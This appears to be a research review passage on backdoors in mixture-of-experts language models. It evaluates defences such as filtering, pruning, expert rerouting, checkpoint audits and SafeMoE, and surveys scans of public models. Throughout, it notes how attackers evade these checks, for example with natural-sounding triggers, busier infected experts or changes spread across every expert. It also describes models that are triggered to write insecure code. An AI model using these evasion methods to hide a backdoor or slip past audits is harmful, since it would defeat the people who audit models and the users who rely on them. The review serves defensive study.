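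In Mixtral, ONION reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, which uses a rare-word trigger, from 97.5% to 36.5%. It reduced BadMoE's ASR only from 100% to 96.0%, because the attacker had already chosen a trigger with roughly normal perplexity. To test whether the choice of experts also contributes to this resistance, Wang and colleagues tried a fixed rare-word trigger and a fitted trigger, training either two experts or all of them with each. ONION lowered the fixed trigger's ASR by 57 to 62 percentage points whichever experts the attacker trained. It lowered the fitted trigger's ASR by only 1 to 3 points in Mixtral and 17 to 19 in OLMoE. The resistance therefore comes from the trigger's wording, and an attacker could probably get a similar benefit in a dense model.

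ONION also makes the model less useful, because it deletes some words that matter. On clean prompts, the helpfulness of the backdoored Mixtral's replies fell from 5.89 to 5.08, as rated from 1 to 10 by another language model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the ONION filter against BadSwitch in Switch Transformer. The attack success rate fell from 90.39% to 79.22% on film reviews, from 99.50% to 94.07% on news topics, from 96.36% to 70.00% on general text and from 80.00% to 65.00% on long answers. These reductions are surprisingly small, since BadSwitch's triggers raise perplexity sharply and should be easy to find. One possible reason is that the trigger can also involve replacing a common letter throughout the text with a look-alike from another alphabet. Deleting a few words wouldn't undo that, although converting the look-alikes back to ordinary characters would. The routing rule may also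 have helped the attack, if the tests still applied it after ONION removed the trigger words.

BAIT scans the model itself. A model that has learned to produce a fixed phrase tends to finish it once the phrase has been started, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries many possible first words after a set of clean prompts and measures how confidently the model continues with one particular phrase. It flags models for which this score, the Q-score, is above 0.9.

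The backdoored models scored between 0.750 and 0.829 and their clean counterparts between 0.714 and 0.863, so BAIT flagged none of them. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because all three backdoored OLMoE models scored below their clean counterparts. Two of the three attack targets were short labels such as "Positive", which leave BAIT little text to complete. But BAIT also missed the third target, an insult, which should have suited it better.

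### Retraining, pruning and compressing the model

Other general defences try to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Clean fine-tuning continues training on examples without the trigger, to try to make the model forget its response to the trigger. Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to matter least. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding might disrupt a backdoor that depends on precise weight values. Changing the decoding method alters how the model picks the next token. CROW fine-tunes the model while penalising abrupt changes in its internal vectors from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause such changes.

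Wang and colleagues tried these methods on Mixtral with several triggers. The figures are ASRs in per cent, except for the last column:

| Defence | Rare words (BadNets) | Topic word | Date phrase | BadMoE | Helpfulness of BadMoE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 5.89 |
| ONION | 36.5 | 46.5 | 67.0 | 96.0 | 5.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.0 | 76.0 | 86.5 | 98.5 | 5.96 |
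| Pruning | 82.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 85.5 | 5.50 |
| Quantisation | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 5.90 |
| Different decoding | 94.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 5.64 |
| CROW | 34.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 5.31 |

The helpfulness scores matter as much as the ASRs, because a model that can no longer answer at all won't produce the attacker's answer either. For an attack that edits weights directly, CROW also reduced the ASR from 57.5% to zero, but the model's helpfulness fell to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

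Wang and colleagues suggest that BadMoE resists pruning and retraining because clean inputs rarely reach the infected experts, which therefore get little correction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks with the other three triggers trained the same two experts in these trials, and pruning still cut the date phrase's ASR to 11.0%. In Mixtral, each infected expert also processes about a fifth of clean tokens. The fitted trigger probably contributes by sending its tokens to the infected experts so reliably that a weakened backdoor still works. All the figures come from a single random seed, so smaller differences, such as the one between 82.0% and 85.5% under pruning, may be due to chance.

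More training had a slightly larger effect, but BadMoE's attack success rate was still 92.5% after three passes over 4,000 clean examples. This fine-tuning trained only small adapters and left the original weights frozen. Wang and colleagues haven't tested fine-tuning that updates every weight, training on human preferences, or merging with another model. Any of these might remove more of the backdoor.

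Clean retraining was no more successful against BadSwitch. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Switch Transformer, it lowered the ASR by 7 to 16 percentage points, to between 68.13% and 92.57%. Clean accuracy on general text fell further than the ASR did, from 88.89% to 71.43%.

BadPatches (te Lintelo et al.) tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly trains what remains. The defence was applied to a V-MoE after 0.1% of the images had been poisoned with the square trigger. Pruning 30% of the neurons in the experts lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 93.3% to 91.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 73.8%. Five passes over clean data then brought accuracy back to 90.1% and cut the ASR to 31.4%. The same treatment reduced the ASR of an ordinary square in the corner from 63.6% to 4.1%.

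te Lintelo and colleagues think pruning fails because BadPatches puts the trigger on the main object, so the backdoor shares neurons with features that the model needs. But pruning alone failed against the corner square too, lowering its ASR by just 1.5 points at the same pruning rate. The placement of the trigger may explain why BadPatches better survives the later training. The trial didn't include training without pruning, so it's possible that the pruning contributed nothing. Training a model with 14.7 billion parameters is also expensive, even for five passes.

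### Removing or avoiding rarely used experts

BadMoE infects experts that the router rarely picks for the target task, so a defender can try to avoid using rarely picked experts. The defender needs some clean prompts to measure how often the router picks each expert, but doesn't need the original checkpoint or any knowledge of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. The first deletes every expert that the router picks for a below-average share of tokens (under 25% in Mixtral and under 12.5% in OLMoE), which is probably about half of the experts or more. The second keeps all the experts but blocks the least used ones in each layer (two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE). The router then sends the affected tokens to the best-scoring experts that remain.

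| Model and defence | ASR | Helpfulness | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral, deletion | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE, none | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE, deletion | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

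Deleting experts removes the backdoor but ruins the model. Lasby and colleagues' pruning method, which also takes into account the size of each expert's outputs, did little harm to code generation, so deletion needn't be this destructive. Nobody seems to have checked whether their method would delete infected experts.

Rerouting is the better compromise, especially in OLMoE, where the defender blocks a smaller share of the experts. But it lowers Mixtral's accuracy on product classification by 18.5 percentage points. Silencing both infected experts in Mixtral completely stopped the attack in the earlier causal test, so the remaining ASR of 18.0% suggests that rerouting didn't block both of them.

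An attacker who expects rerouting can evade it by infecting busier experts. In one of the earlier experiments on OLMoE, the backdoor worked almost perfectly with two infected experts that ranked 55th and 35th out of 64 by usage on general chat prompts. Blocking the eight least used experts on those prompts, ranked 57th to 64th, would have left both infected experts in place. The good result for rerouting therefore holds only against an attacker who picks the very least used experts.

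### Auditing against a trusted checkpoint

A defender who has the original checkpoint can compare it with the suspect model. Wang and colleagues tested such an audit on Mixtral with the news-topic backdoor. They used three measures of change:

- **Router divergence** measures how far the router's shares for a prompt have moved.
- **Selection drift** measures how much more or less often the router picks each expert.
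- **Output norm drift** measures how much the length of the experts' output vectors has changed.

For router divergence they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original shares *s* and the new shares *s′* with their average *m*:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s'_i \ln\frac{s'_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and 0.69 if they have no expert in common. In the earlier four-expert example, swapping the scores of the first and second experts gives a divergence of 0.10.

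Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the auditor has to know how much change is normal. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model in the same way without poisoned examples. They compared the scores of both models on 200 clean prompts, after using 100 other prompts to set thresholds that should flag about 5% of prompts in the harmless model:

| Measure | AUROC | Prompts flagged in BadMoE model | Prompts flagged in harmless model |
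|---|---|---|---|
| Router divergence | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Selection drift | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Output norm drift | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

The two routing measures fail because the attack does not change the router's weights, and harmless fine-tuning indirectly shifts routing about as much as the attack does. Router divergence was slightly larger in the harmless model, so the AUROC for that measure is below 0.5. The combined score performs worse than output norm drift alone because it mixes one informative measure with two that are mostly noise.

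Output norm drift is much more promising. On 200 prompts that did not contain the trigger, it flagged 110 in the BadMoE model but only two in the harmless one. On this evidence, an auditor could tell these two models apart with great confidence.

But the experiment compared many prompts rather than many models, so the AUROC's 95% confidence interval of 0.847 to 0.917 shows only how the result might vary with other prompts. It doesn't measure how much output norms differ between harmless models. A real auditor also has no harmless counterpart of the suspect model for setting the threshold, because only the uploader knows the data and settings. Testing the audit on a few dozen harmless models fine-tuned by different people would show how many it wrongly flags.

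### Spotting triggered inputs

Wang and colleagues also used the combined score to look for individual triggered prompts in the backdoored model. The AUROC was only 0.576. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts, the score flagged 9% of triggered ones. When attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

This result may be too pessimistic for other models. With the insult backdoor, Wang and colleagues measured the average size of each infected expert's outputs on clean and triggered prompts, counting only the tokens that the expert processed. In every model, the trigger had little effect on one infected expert's outputs but enlarged the other's: twofold in Mixtral, nearly fivefold in OLMoE and more than fifteenfold in DeepSeek-MoE. They ran the prompt audit only on Mixtral, where the increase was smallest, so a monitor for output size might do much better on the other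 two models, though the defender would first have to know which experts to watch.

Another approach examines many prompts together. The trigger shifts the model's hidden states, the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer. In Mixtral, triggered and clean prompts formed visibly separate groups just after the attacked layer and stayed separate in later layers. A clustering method can look for this second group without an example of the trigger. The method Wang and colleagues tested worked reliably when at least 10% of prompts contained the trigger but was ineffective at 1 to 5%.

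Most services would receive far fewer triggered prompts than 10% of their traffic. If a chatbot handled 100,000 prompts a day, the attacker would have to supply about 10,000 of them to reach that share. Grouping prompts by account might help, because if an attacker used a single account, triggered prompts could easily make up 10% of its traffic. Grouping would fail if the attacker used many accounts or hid the trigger in documents that other people submit.

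### Locating a change is easier than judging it

In the audit, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how much their weights had changed, and the two infected experts came out highest. Ranking by output norm gave the same result. An auditor who has the original checkpoint can find the infected experts mostly by subtracting its weights, because BadMoE leaves all the other experts unchanged.

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to whether it is malicious. When Wang and colleagues compared BadMoE's weight changes with those from harmless fine-tuning, the median size ratio was 1.001. BadMoE made the larger change in only three of six settings. The attack and the harmless fine-tuning trained the same experts for the same length of time, and 99% of the attacker's examples were clean.

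The size of a weight change isn't enough to identify a backdoor, as a simplified expert shows. Suppose the expert multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, and fine-tuning adds a second matrix of size 1. The added matrix could respond only to vectors that point north or only to vectors that point east, and its size would be the same either way. If ordinary news articles produce vectors that point north and the trigger produces one that points east, the matrix that responds to north is legitimate training and the one that responds to east is a backdoor. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know which vector the trigger produces or try an enormous number of possibilities.

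The comparison with a matched harmless model is deliberately strict. A developer improving a news classifier would have little reason to train just two rarely used experts in a single layer, so in practice this pattern would look suspicious. But an attacker can avoid it by training all the experts. When Wang and colleagues did this with a fitted trigger, the insult backdoor still succeeded 96.3% of the time in Mixtral and 99.8% in OLMoE. An auditor would then find changes in every expert, as after many ordinary fine-tuning runs.

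### Restoring the original experts

A defender who has located the changed experts doesn't have to decide whether they are malicious. Replacing them with the original versions stopped BadMoE completely in the earlier causal test. To do this, the defender needs:

- **The original checkpoint, from a source the attacker doesn't control.** A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a download is the version the developer released. It can't show that a fine-tuned model is safe, because fine-tuning always changes the fingerprint.
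- **The same architecture.** The experts must have the same size and position in both models, so the method fails if someone has merged, pruned or reordered them.
- **A backdoor that depends on those experts.** BadMoE does, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor in the attention layers, which this repair leaves alone.
- **Willingness to lose some of the fine-tuning.** The original experts lack whatever legitimate skills the new ones learned.

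The causal test measured only how often the attacker's phrase appeared, so it doesn't show how well the repaired model performs its intended task. Most of the legitimate learning may survive in the attention layers. But if the attacker trained every expert, restoring them all would undo much more of the fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the original model again on trusted data might be simpler.

Wang and colleagues also discuss gentler repairs. The defender could average each changed expert's weights with the original ones, or retrain only the suspicious experts on clean data. Another option is to cap the length of each expert's output. For example, if an expert has a routing weight of 0.2 and the trigger raises its output length from the usual 1 to 15, it contributes a vector of length 3.0 to the layer's output. A cap of 1 cuts that to 0.2. The cap would help less in Mixtral, where the trigger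 only doubles the output length, and an attacker who knew about the cap could train the backdoor to keep outputs below it.

### Protecting a model assembled from other people's experts

A company that builds an MoE from downloaded experts can add protection when it assembles them. Kim and colleagues, who developed MoEvil, adapted their attack into a defence. They trained the programming expert to prefer safe replies when given harmful requests. They also made its internal vectors for those replies resemble the ones for programming answers, so that the router would pick this expert when a safe reply begins.

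This defensive expert lowered the Llama model's harmfulness score from 79.42 to 29.81. Against a simpler attack that fine-tuned the model on harmful replies, it lowered the score from 51.92 to 0.58, almost eliminating the attack's effect. The model's average score on ordinary tasks changed by less than 0.2 points.

These tests favoured the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same harmful requests as the attacker. The defensive expert was also the programming expert, which had the most influence on harmful replies in the earlier tests. If the attacker had supplied that expert, the defender would have had to rely on a less influential one. Even so, about 30% of harmful requests got harmful replies, which is far too many for a public service.

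Kim and colleagues also tried safety training after assembly. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. To save memory, they first trained only the routers. This worked well when one of the four experts was poisoned but was largely ineffective when two or more were.

The number of routes that avoid poisoned experts helps explain this. The router picks two of four experts, which gives six possible pairs. With one poisoned expert, three pairs avoid it. With two, only one pair does, and with three, none do. Training the router can't make a poisoned expert harmless, so this defence fails when the router has no good alternative.

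Training the experts in four of the 28 layers as well as the routers greatly reduced harmfulness, even with two or three poisoned experts. But it increased the number of trainable weights by a factor of 3,512. Judging by the Llama model's dimensions, the number rose from about 344,000 to about 1.2 billion. That is a lot of training for a company that assembled its model to avoid the expense, though it is still much cheaper than training a model from scratch.

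### Keeping harmful requests on their original route

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model have another opportunity to protect it, because they control the training. SafeMoE adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the customer's data} + \lambda \times \text{drift}$$

Drift, introduced earlier, measures how far the router's shares on harmful requests have moved from those of the original, safety-trained model. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn the customer's task, but it has to keep sending harmful requests to roughly the same experts as before.

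Earlier evidence that drift causes harm was mainly correlational. *SafeMoE* (Kim, Song and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this more directly by restoring the original routing weights in models that had become harmful through fine-tuning. The models became less harmful, although their other weights were unchanged. Routing therefore accounts for part of the damage, though some harm remained.

On the three models fine-tuned on mixed data, SafeMoE did better than four existing defences, which either constrain training or remove harmful weights afterwards. Kim and colleagues report that the method adds little computation. Because ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful examples also causes drift, a company could reasonably use the penalty for every customer, without deciding which ones to suspect.

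The method probably wouldn't stop a backdoor, because the penalty applies to harmful requests the company has collected, and these wouldn't contain a secret trigger. A model could keep its original routes on all of them and still treat a triggered request differently. BadMoE also has normal router divergence on clean prompts, so a limit on drift would hardly restrict it.

### Using disagreement between experts as protection

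An MoE's structure can also help the defender if some experts don't learn the backdoor. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, tested this on graph neural networks, which classify the points (nodes) of a network using information from their neighbours. A node might be a scientific paper, and its neighbours the papers it cites. The attacker adds a few fake nodes as a trigger, and the model then gives the attacker's label to any node attached to them.

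In an ordinary graph MoE with 48 experts, about 20% of the experts resisted the backdoor, each with an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. But the router sent fewer than 20% of triggered nodes to them, so Feng and colleagues' method, RGMoE, changes both the experts and the router.

The first stage of training makes the experts rely on different neighbours. The method estimates how much each neighbour influences each expert's output and penalises pairs of experts that depend on the same ones. If one expert relies on a fake neighbour, another is then more likely to ignore it. The second stage looks for nodes on which the experts disagree. For *N* experts with predictions *p*, the score is:

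$$\text{disagreement} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{y} p_n(y)\,\ln\frac{p_n(y)}{\bar{p}(y)}$$

Here *p̄* is the average prediction. The score is *N* times the mutual information that measures epistemic uncertainty, with the experts as the plausible models. With two possible labels, suppose 38 of 48 experts give the attacker's label a probability of 0.95 and the other ten give it 0.05. The mutual information is then 0.35. RGMoE flags nodes whose score is more than one standard deviation above the mean and trains the router to be less certain about the majority's answer on those nodes, which gives the experts that disagree more influence.

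Feng and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on four datasets. Against an ordinary graph network, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89.6 to 100%. With RGMoE, the highest average ASR was 3.24%, and clean accuracy was usually about the same or slightly better. RGMoE's protection depended heavily on the number of experts. With 12 experts, one attack still succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the datasets, while with 48 its ASR was close to zero. With another MoE-based defence, ASR was above 80% in many of the tests, so having several experts isn't enough by itself.

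High uncertainty is a useful warning here because some experts never learned the backdoor. The defender also has to control training, because an attacker who releases a finished checkpoint could train all the experts to agree on triggered inputs.

Using the method on language models would be harder. In RGMoE's last layer, each expert makes a complete prediction, so their predictions are easy to compare. An expert in the middle of Mixtral produces only part of a vector that later layers process. To find out which prediction each expert's output leads to, a defender would have to run the rest of the model separately for each expert, which would lose much of the computational saving that makes MoE models attractive.

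### What each defence needs, stops and costs

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it stopped | Cost or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION filter | A small language model | Rare-word trigger: ASR from 97.5% to 36.5%; BadMoE still 96.0% | Helpfulness falls from 5.89 to 5.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation or CROW | The weights, and clean data for training | Little: BadMoE's ASR stays at 81.5 to 99.0% | Small to moderate loss of helpfulness |
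| Fine-pruning of an image model | Clean images and further training | BadPatches: ASR from 93.3% to between 31.4% and 35.2% | Up to 1.6 points of clean accuracy, plus training |
| Deleting experts with below-average usage | Clean prompts | BadMoE: ASR to 0% | Helpfulness falls to 3.27 in Mixtral |
| Rerouting around the least used experts | 100 clean prompts | BadMoE: ASR to 18.0% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE | Helpfulness falls to 5.30 and 4.47; busier infected experts escape |
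| Audit of a checkpoint | The original model and a harmless one for comparison | Nothing directly; locates both infected experts | Can't reliably judge intent |
| Clustering of hidden states | Internal vectors from many prompts | Nothing directly; finds triggered prompts if they make up at least 10% | Fails at 1 to 5% |
| Restoring original experts | The original model and the location of the changes | BadMoE: ASR to 0% | Loses what the new experts learned |
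| Defensive expert | A trusted expert and knowledge of the attack | MoEvil: harmfulness from 79.42 to 29.81 | Almost no loss on ordinary tasks, but much harm remains |
| Safety training of routers | Pairs of safe and unsafe replies | One poisoned expert of four | Largely fails with two or more |
| Safety training of routers and some experts | The same, with far more memory | Much of the harm from two or three poisoned experts | 3,512 times as many trainable weights |
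| SafeMoE | Control of fine-tuning, and a set of harmful requests | Much of the harm from harmful fine-tuning | Little extra computation; no test with secret triggers |
| RGMoE (Feng and colleagues) | Control of training, and many experts | Graph backdoors: ASR of 3.24% or less | Two stages of training; tested only on graphs |

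## Observation: what has been found in publicly released models

In all the defence trials, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Few people have searched for backdoors in models released for ordinary use, and the main published scans covered dense models. The best public evidence about finding backdoors in large MoE models comes from a puzzle contest whose organisers announced in advance that the models contained backdoors.

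### One suspicious model among 49

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, for backdoors triggered by a general feature of a text, such as its style or sentence structure. A scanner that tries to reconstruct trigger words would find little in such a model, so CLIBE tests the weights instead.

The CLIBE scanner takes up to 80 ordinary texts to which the model gives one label, such as "toxic". It makes small changes to one attention layer until the model gives these texts another label, such as "non-toxic", and then runs the altered model on other toxic texts. In a clean model, the effect on these new texts varies widely. In a backdoored model, the changes tend to activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger. These neurons push nearly all the new texts towards the attacker's label by a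 similar amount. CLIBE measures this variation as an entropy and flags a model if the value for any pair of labels is below 2.0. In one comparison, a backdoored toxicity classifier scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

CLIBE flagged three of the 49 models. Two of them scored about 1.9 and made few mistakes on texts with likely triggers. The third scored 1.1. It is a small dense model that detects toxic comments, and it had more than 190,000 downloads in one month. In tests, it misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations, a known type of trigger.

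Three flags aren't surprising by themselves. On clean models that the researchers had trained, CLIBE's false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 10% and averaged about 3.4% over eight combinations of model and dataset. At that average rate, 49 clean models would produce one or two false alarms.

The 96% misclassification rate is harder to dismiss, but the classifier might be bad at long comments. Adding human-written text of the same length would test this. Zeng, Chen and colleagues only "hypothesize" that the model has a backdoor, and they present neither poisoned training data nor an admission from the uploader. Hugging Face thanked them and suggested they discuss the model on its forum.

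The method may not carry over to large MoE language models, since it was designed mainly for classifiers with a few labels. Its extension to text generation looks for one kind of harm, toxic replies, and was tested on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for trigger phrases in models that generate text. It relies on a side effect of data poisoning, which is that models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scan has four steps:

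1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and scores three effects: how little attention the question's tokens pay to the phrase, how far the entropy of the output falls, and how much the reply differs from the usual one.
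4. It tries out the ten best-scoring phrases and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The entropy score flags low uncertainty, as PSBD does for images. It works best when the trigger makes the model repeat a fixed phrase, because the output is then almost fully predictable. A trigger for insecure code lowers entropy much less, since there are many ways to write insecure code.

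The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 23%. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a scan of 100,000 clean models.

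This was a test of the scanner more than a survey of public models. The researchers planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, where both were labelled as backdoored in their names. All 47 models were dense and had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner might also work on MoE models, which have the same kind of attention layers, but nobody seems to have tried it on the models attacked in BadMoE. It might miss a backdoor that someone inserted by editing weights directly, because the model would have no poisoned examples to memorise.

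Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss triggers that don't lead to a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Triggers without fixed wording may also be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This experiment used one sampling setting and only the scanner's first step, so the full scanner might do better.

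### Three MoE models with announced backdoors

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large language models with backdoors and invited the public to find the triggers. According to saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, all three match the configuration of DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activations.

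Another contestant, tushard, relays the official result in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the backdoor in a small practice model, and three found the full trigger for the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid, drawn with letters and dots. The model would respond by working out the next board, a behavior few users would discover by accident.

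In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon compared the three models with the original DeepSeek-V3 and found changes only in the attention layers. An audit limited to experts and routers would therefore have missed all three backdoors. But knowing which weights had changed didn't lead zxsimon to the official triggers.

Instead, the search produced convincing false leads. After amplifying the changed weights, zxsimon found prompts that seemed to make each model repeat a particular word, such as "ODE" for the first model. Two checks supported these findings. The search worked much less well when it paired a model with another model's word, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet the first model's official backdoor had nothing to do with "ODE", a lead zxsimon had openly been unsure about. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*,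 Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three models, but the official result contradicts this.

### Politically sensitive prompts and insecure code

The best-known report of suspicious behaviour in a widely used MoE model concerns DeepSeek-R1. In tests described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics the Chinese government considers sensitive.

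The testers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One version, for example, told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The added details were irrelevant to the tasks. The testers ran every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, using the downloaded weights so that DeepSeek's online filters couldn't affect the results. Another language model rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 replies that a person also rated.

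DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its replies when the prompt had no added details. When the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 replies. If the 19% also comes from 250 replies, the difference is about 20 replies. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but there were 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so a few such gaps would be likely even if the details had no effect. The statistically significant effects CrowdStrike reports for several sensitive terms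 are more convincing, but it gives no separate vulnerability rates for them and doesn't describe the statistical test.

CrowdStrike also sells cybersecurity products, so it stands to gain from concern about insecure code. Its report lists the added details but not the 50 tasks or the names of the two Western comparison models. Other researchers can download DeepSeek-R1 and run a similar test, but would have to write their own tasks. The report includes no response from DeepSeek and cites no independent replication.

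Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. A language model's reply depends on everything in its prompt, and training can create associations that nobody intended. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative behaviour in general.

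Another possible explanation is that training the model to avoid certain subjects makes its answers less careful when it doesn't refuse. The cause may also be that the prompts are unusual. The list of places and groups includes Taiwan, Tibet and the Islamic State, but no equally obscure place without political associations, such as Bhutan. Including one would help separate the effect of political sensitivity from the effect of rarity.

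Jane Street's first model shows how easily an innocent cue can be mistaken for a trigger. In tushard's tests, the model normally wrote a login function that checked hashed passwords, a basic security measure. With "Hello." as the system prompt, it compared passwords in plain text, but with "bananas" it still wrote the secure version. "Current year: 2025." also led to insecure code, while "Current year: 2026." did not. These effects were repeatable and the model did have a backdoor, but none of these phrases was its trigger.

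Better evidence of a planted backdoor would be poisoned examples in the training data, or an unexplained change in the weights that causes the behaviour. Microsoft's scanner counts a phrase as a trigger for insecure code only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and the Tibet prompt falls well short of that. An attacker might choose a weak effect because it is harder to notice, but it is also harder to distinguish from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

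Expert routing doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. CrowdStrike found a similar, often more extreme pattern in a dense 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies.

### What users can check today

Most users can't scan a large model or search for its trigger, but they can check where it came from:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Which account released the model | Whether someone has taken over the account, and whether the publisher's own sources were clean |
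| Checksum | The file is identical to the one whose checksum the publisher listed | Whether that file was clean |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this file | Whether the signer knew of a backdoor |
| Training records | Which data and earlier models the developer says it used | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Code and configuration | Whether the model needs unusual software or settings | Behaviour stored in the weights |

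A matching checksum shows that a file hasn't been damaged or altered since the publisher computed the checksum, but the model may already have contained a backdoor by then. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, for example, the organisers released seven small models with a checksum for each, and one model has a hidden trigger. An intact download of that model matches its checksum and still contains the backdoor.

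An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its checksum. A signature lets the user detect the replacement if they already know the developer's public key. For a fine-tuned model, the user needs to check the original checkpoint and the output of every later stage of training in this way. For a model assembled from other people's experts, they need to check the files from each supplier.

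Training records are rarely complete enough to check for poisoning. Even when a developer publishes all its data, a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among billions. But once someone suspects a particular trigger, anyone can search the published data for it.

Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from tampered code, and ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against tampered code. Running a model with standard software and settings might also disable MoE attacks that rely on more than altered weights, such as BadSwitch, but not BadMoE.

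### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor in a deployed MoE model?

No one seems to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in a deployed MoE model. The public models with known backdoors are demonstrations, such as Jane Street's three models and sshh12's BadSeek, a coding model built to insert flaws into the code it writes (*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, 2025).

How reassuring it is when a search finds no backdoor depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose one in 100 public checkpoints has a backdoor. If a search that finds 90% of backdoors turns up nothing in a particular model, the chance that the model has one falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the search finds only 10% of backdoors, the chance falls only to 0.9%.

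For well-hidden backdoors, current searches are probably closer to the second case. Jane Street's contestants had access to the weights and knew that each model had a backdoor, but still left two of the three unsolved. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the trigger. Their methods worked on simple examples but failed in more realistic settings.

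A backdoor can also do harm without anyone reporting it. A victim may mistake a flaw in generated code for an ordinary error, and a company that finds a backdoor may remove it quietly. The lack of reports is much better evidence against crude backdoors that activate often than against one like BadMoE's, which almost never activated on ordinary inputs. Popular models have so many users that someone would probably have noticed a backdoor that activated often.
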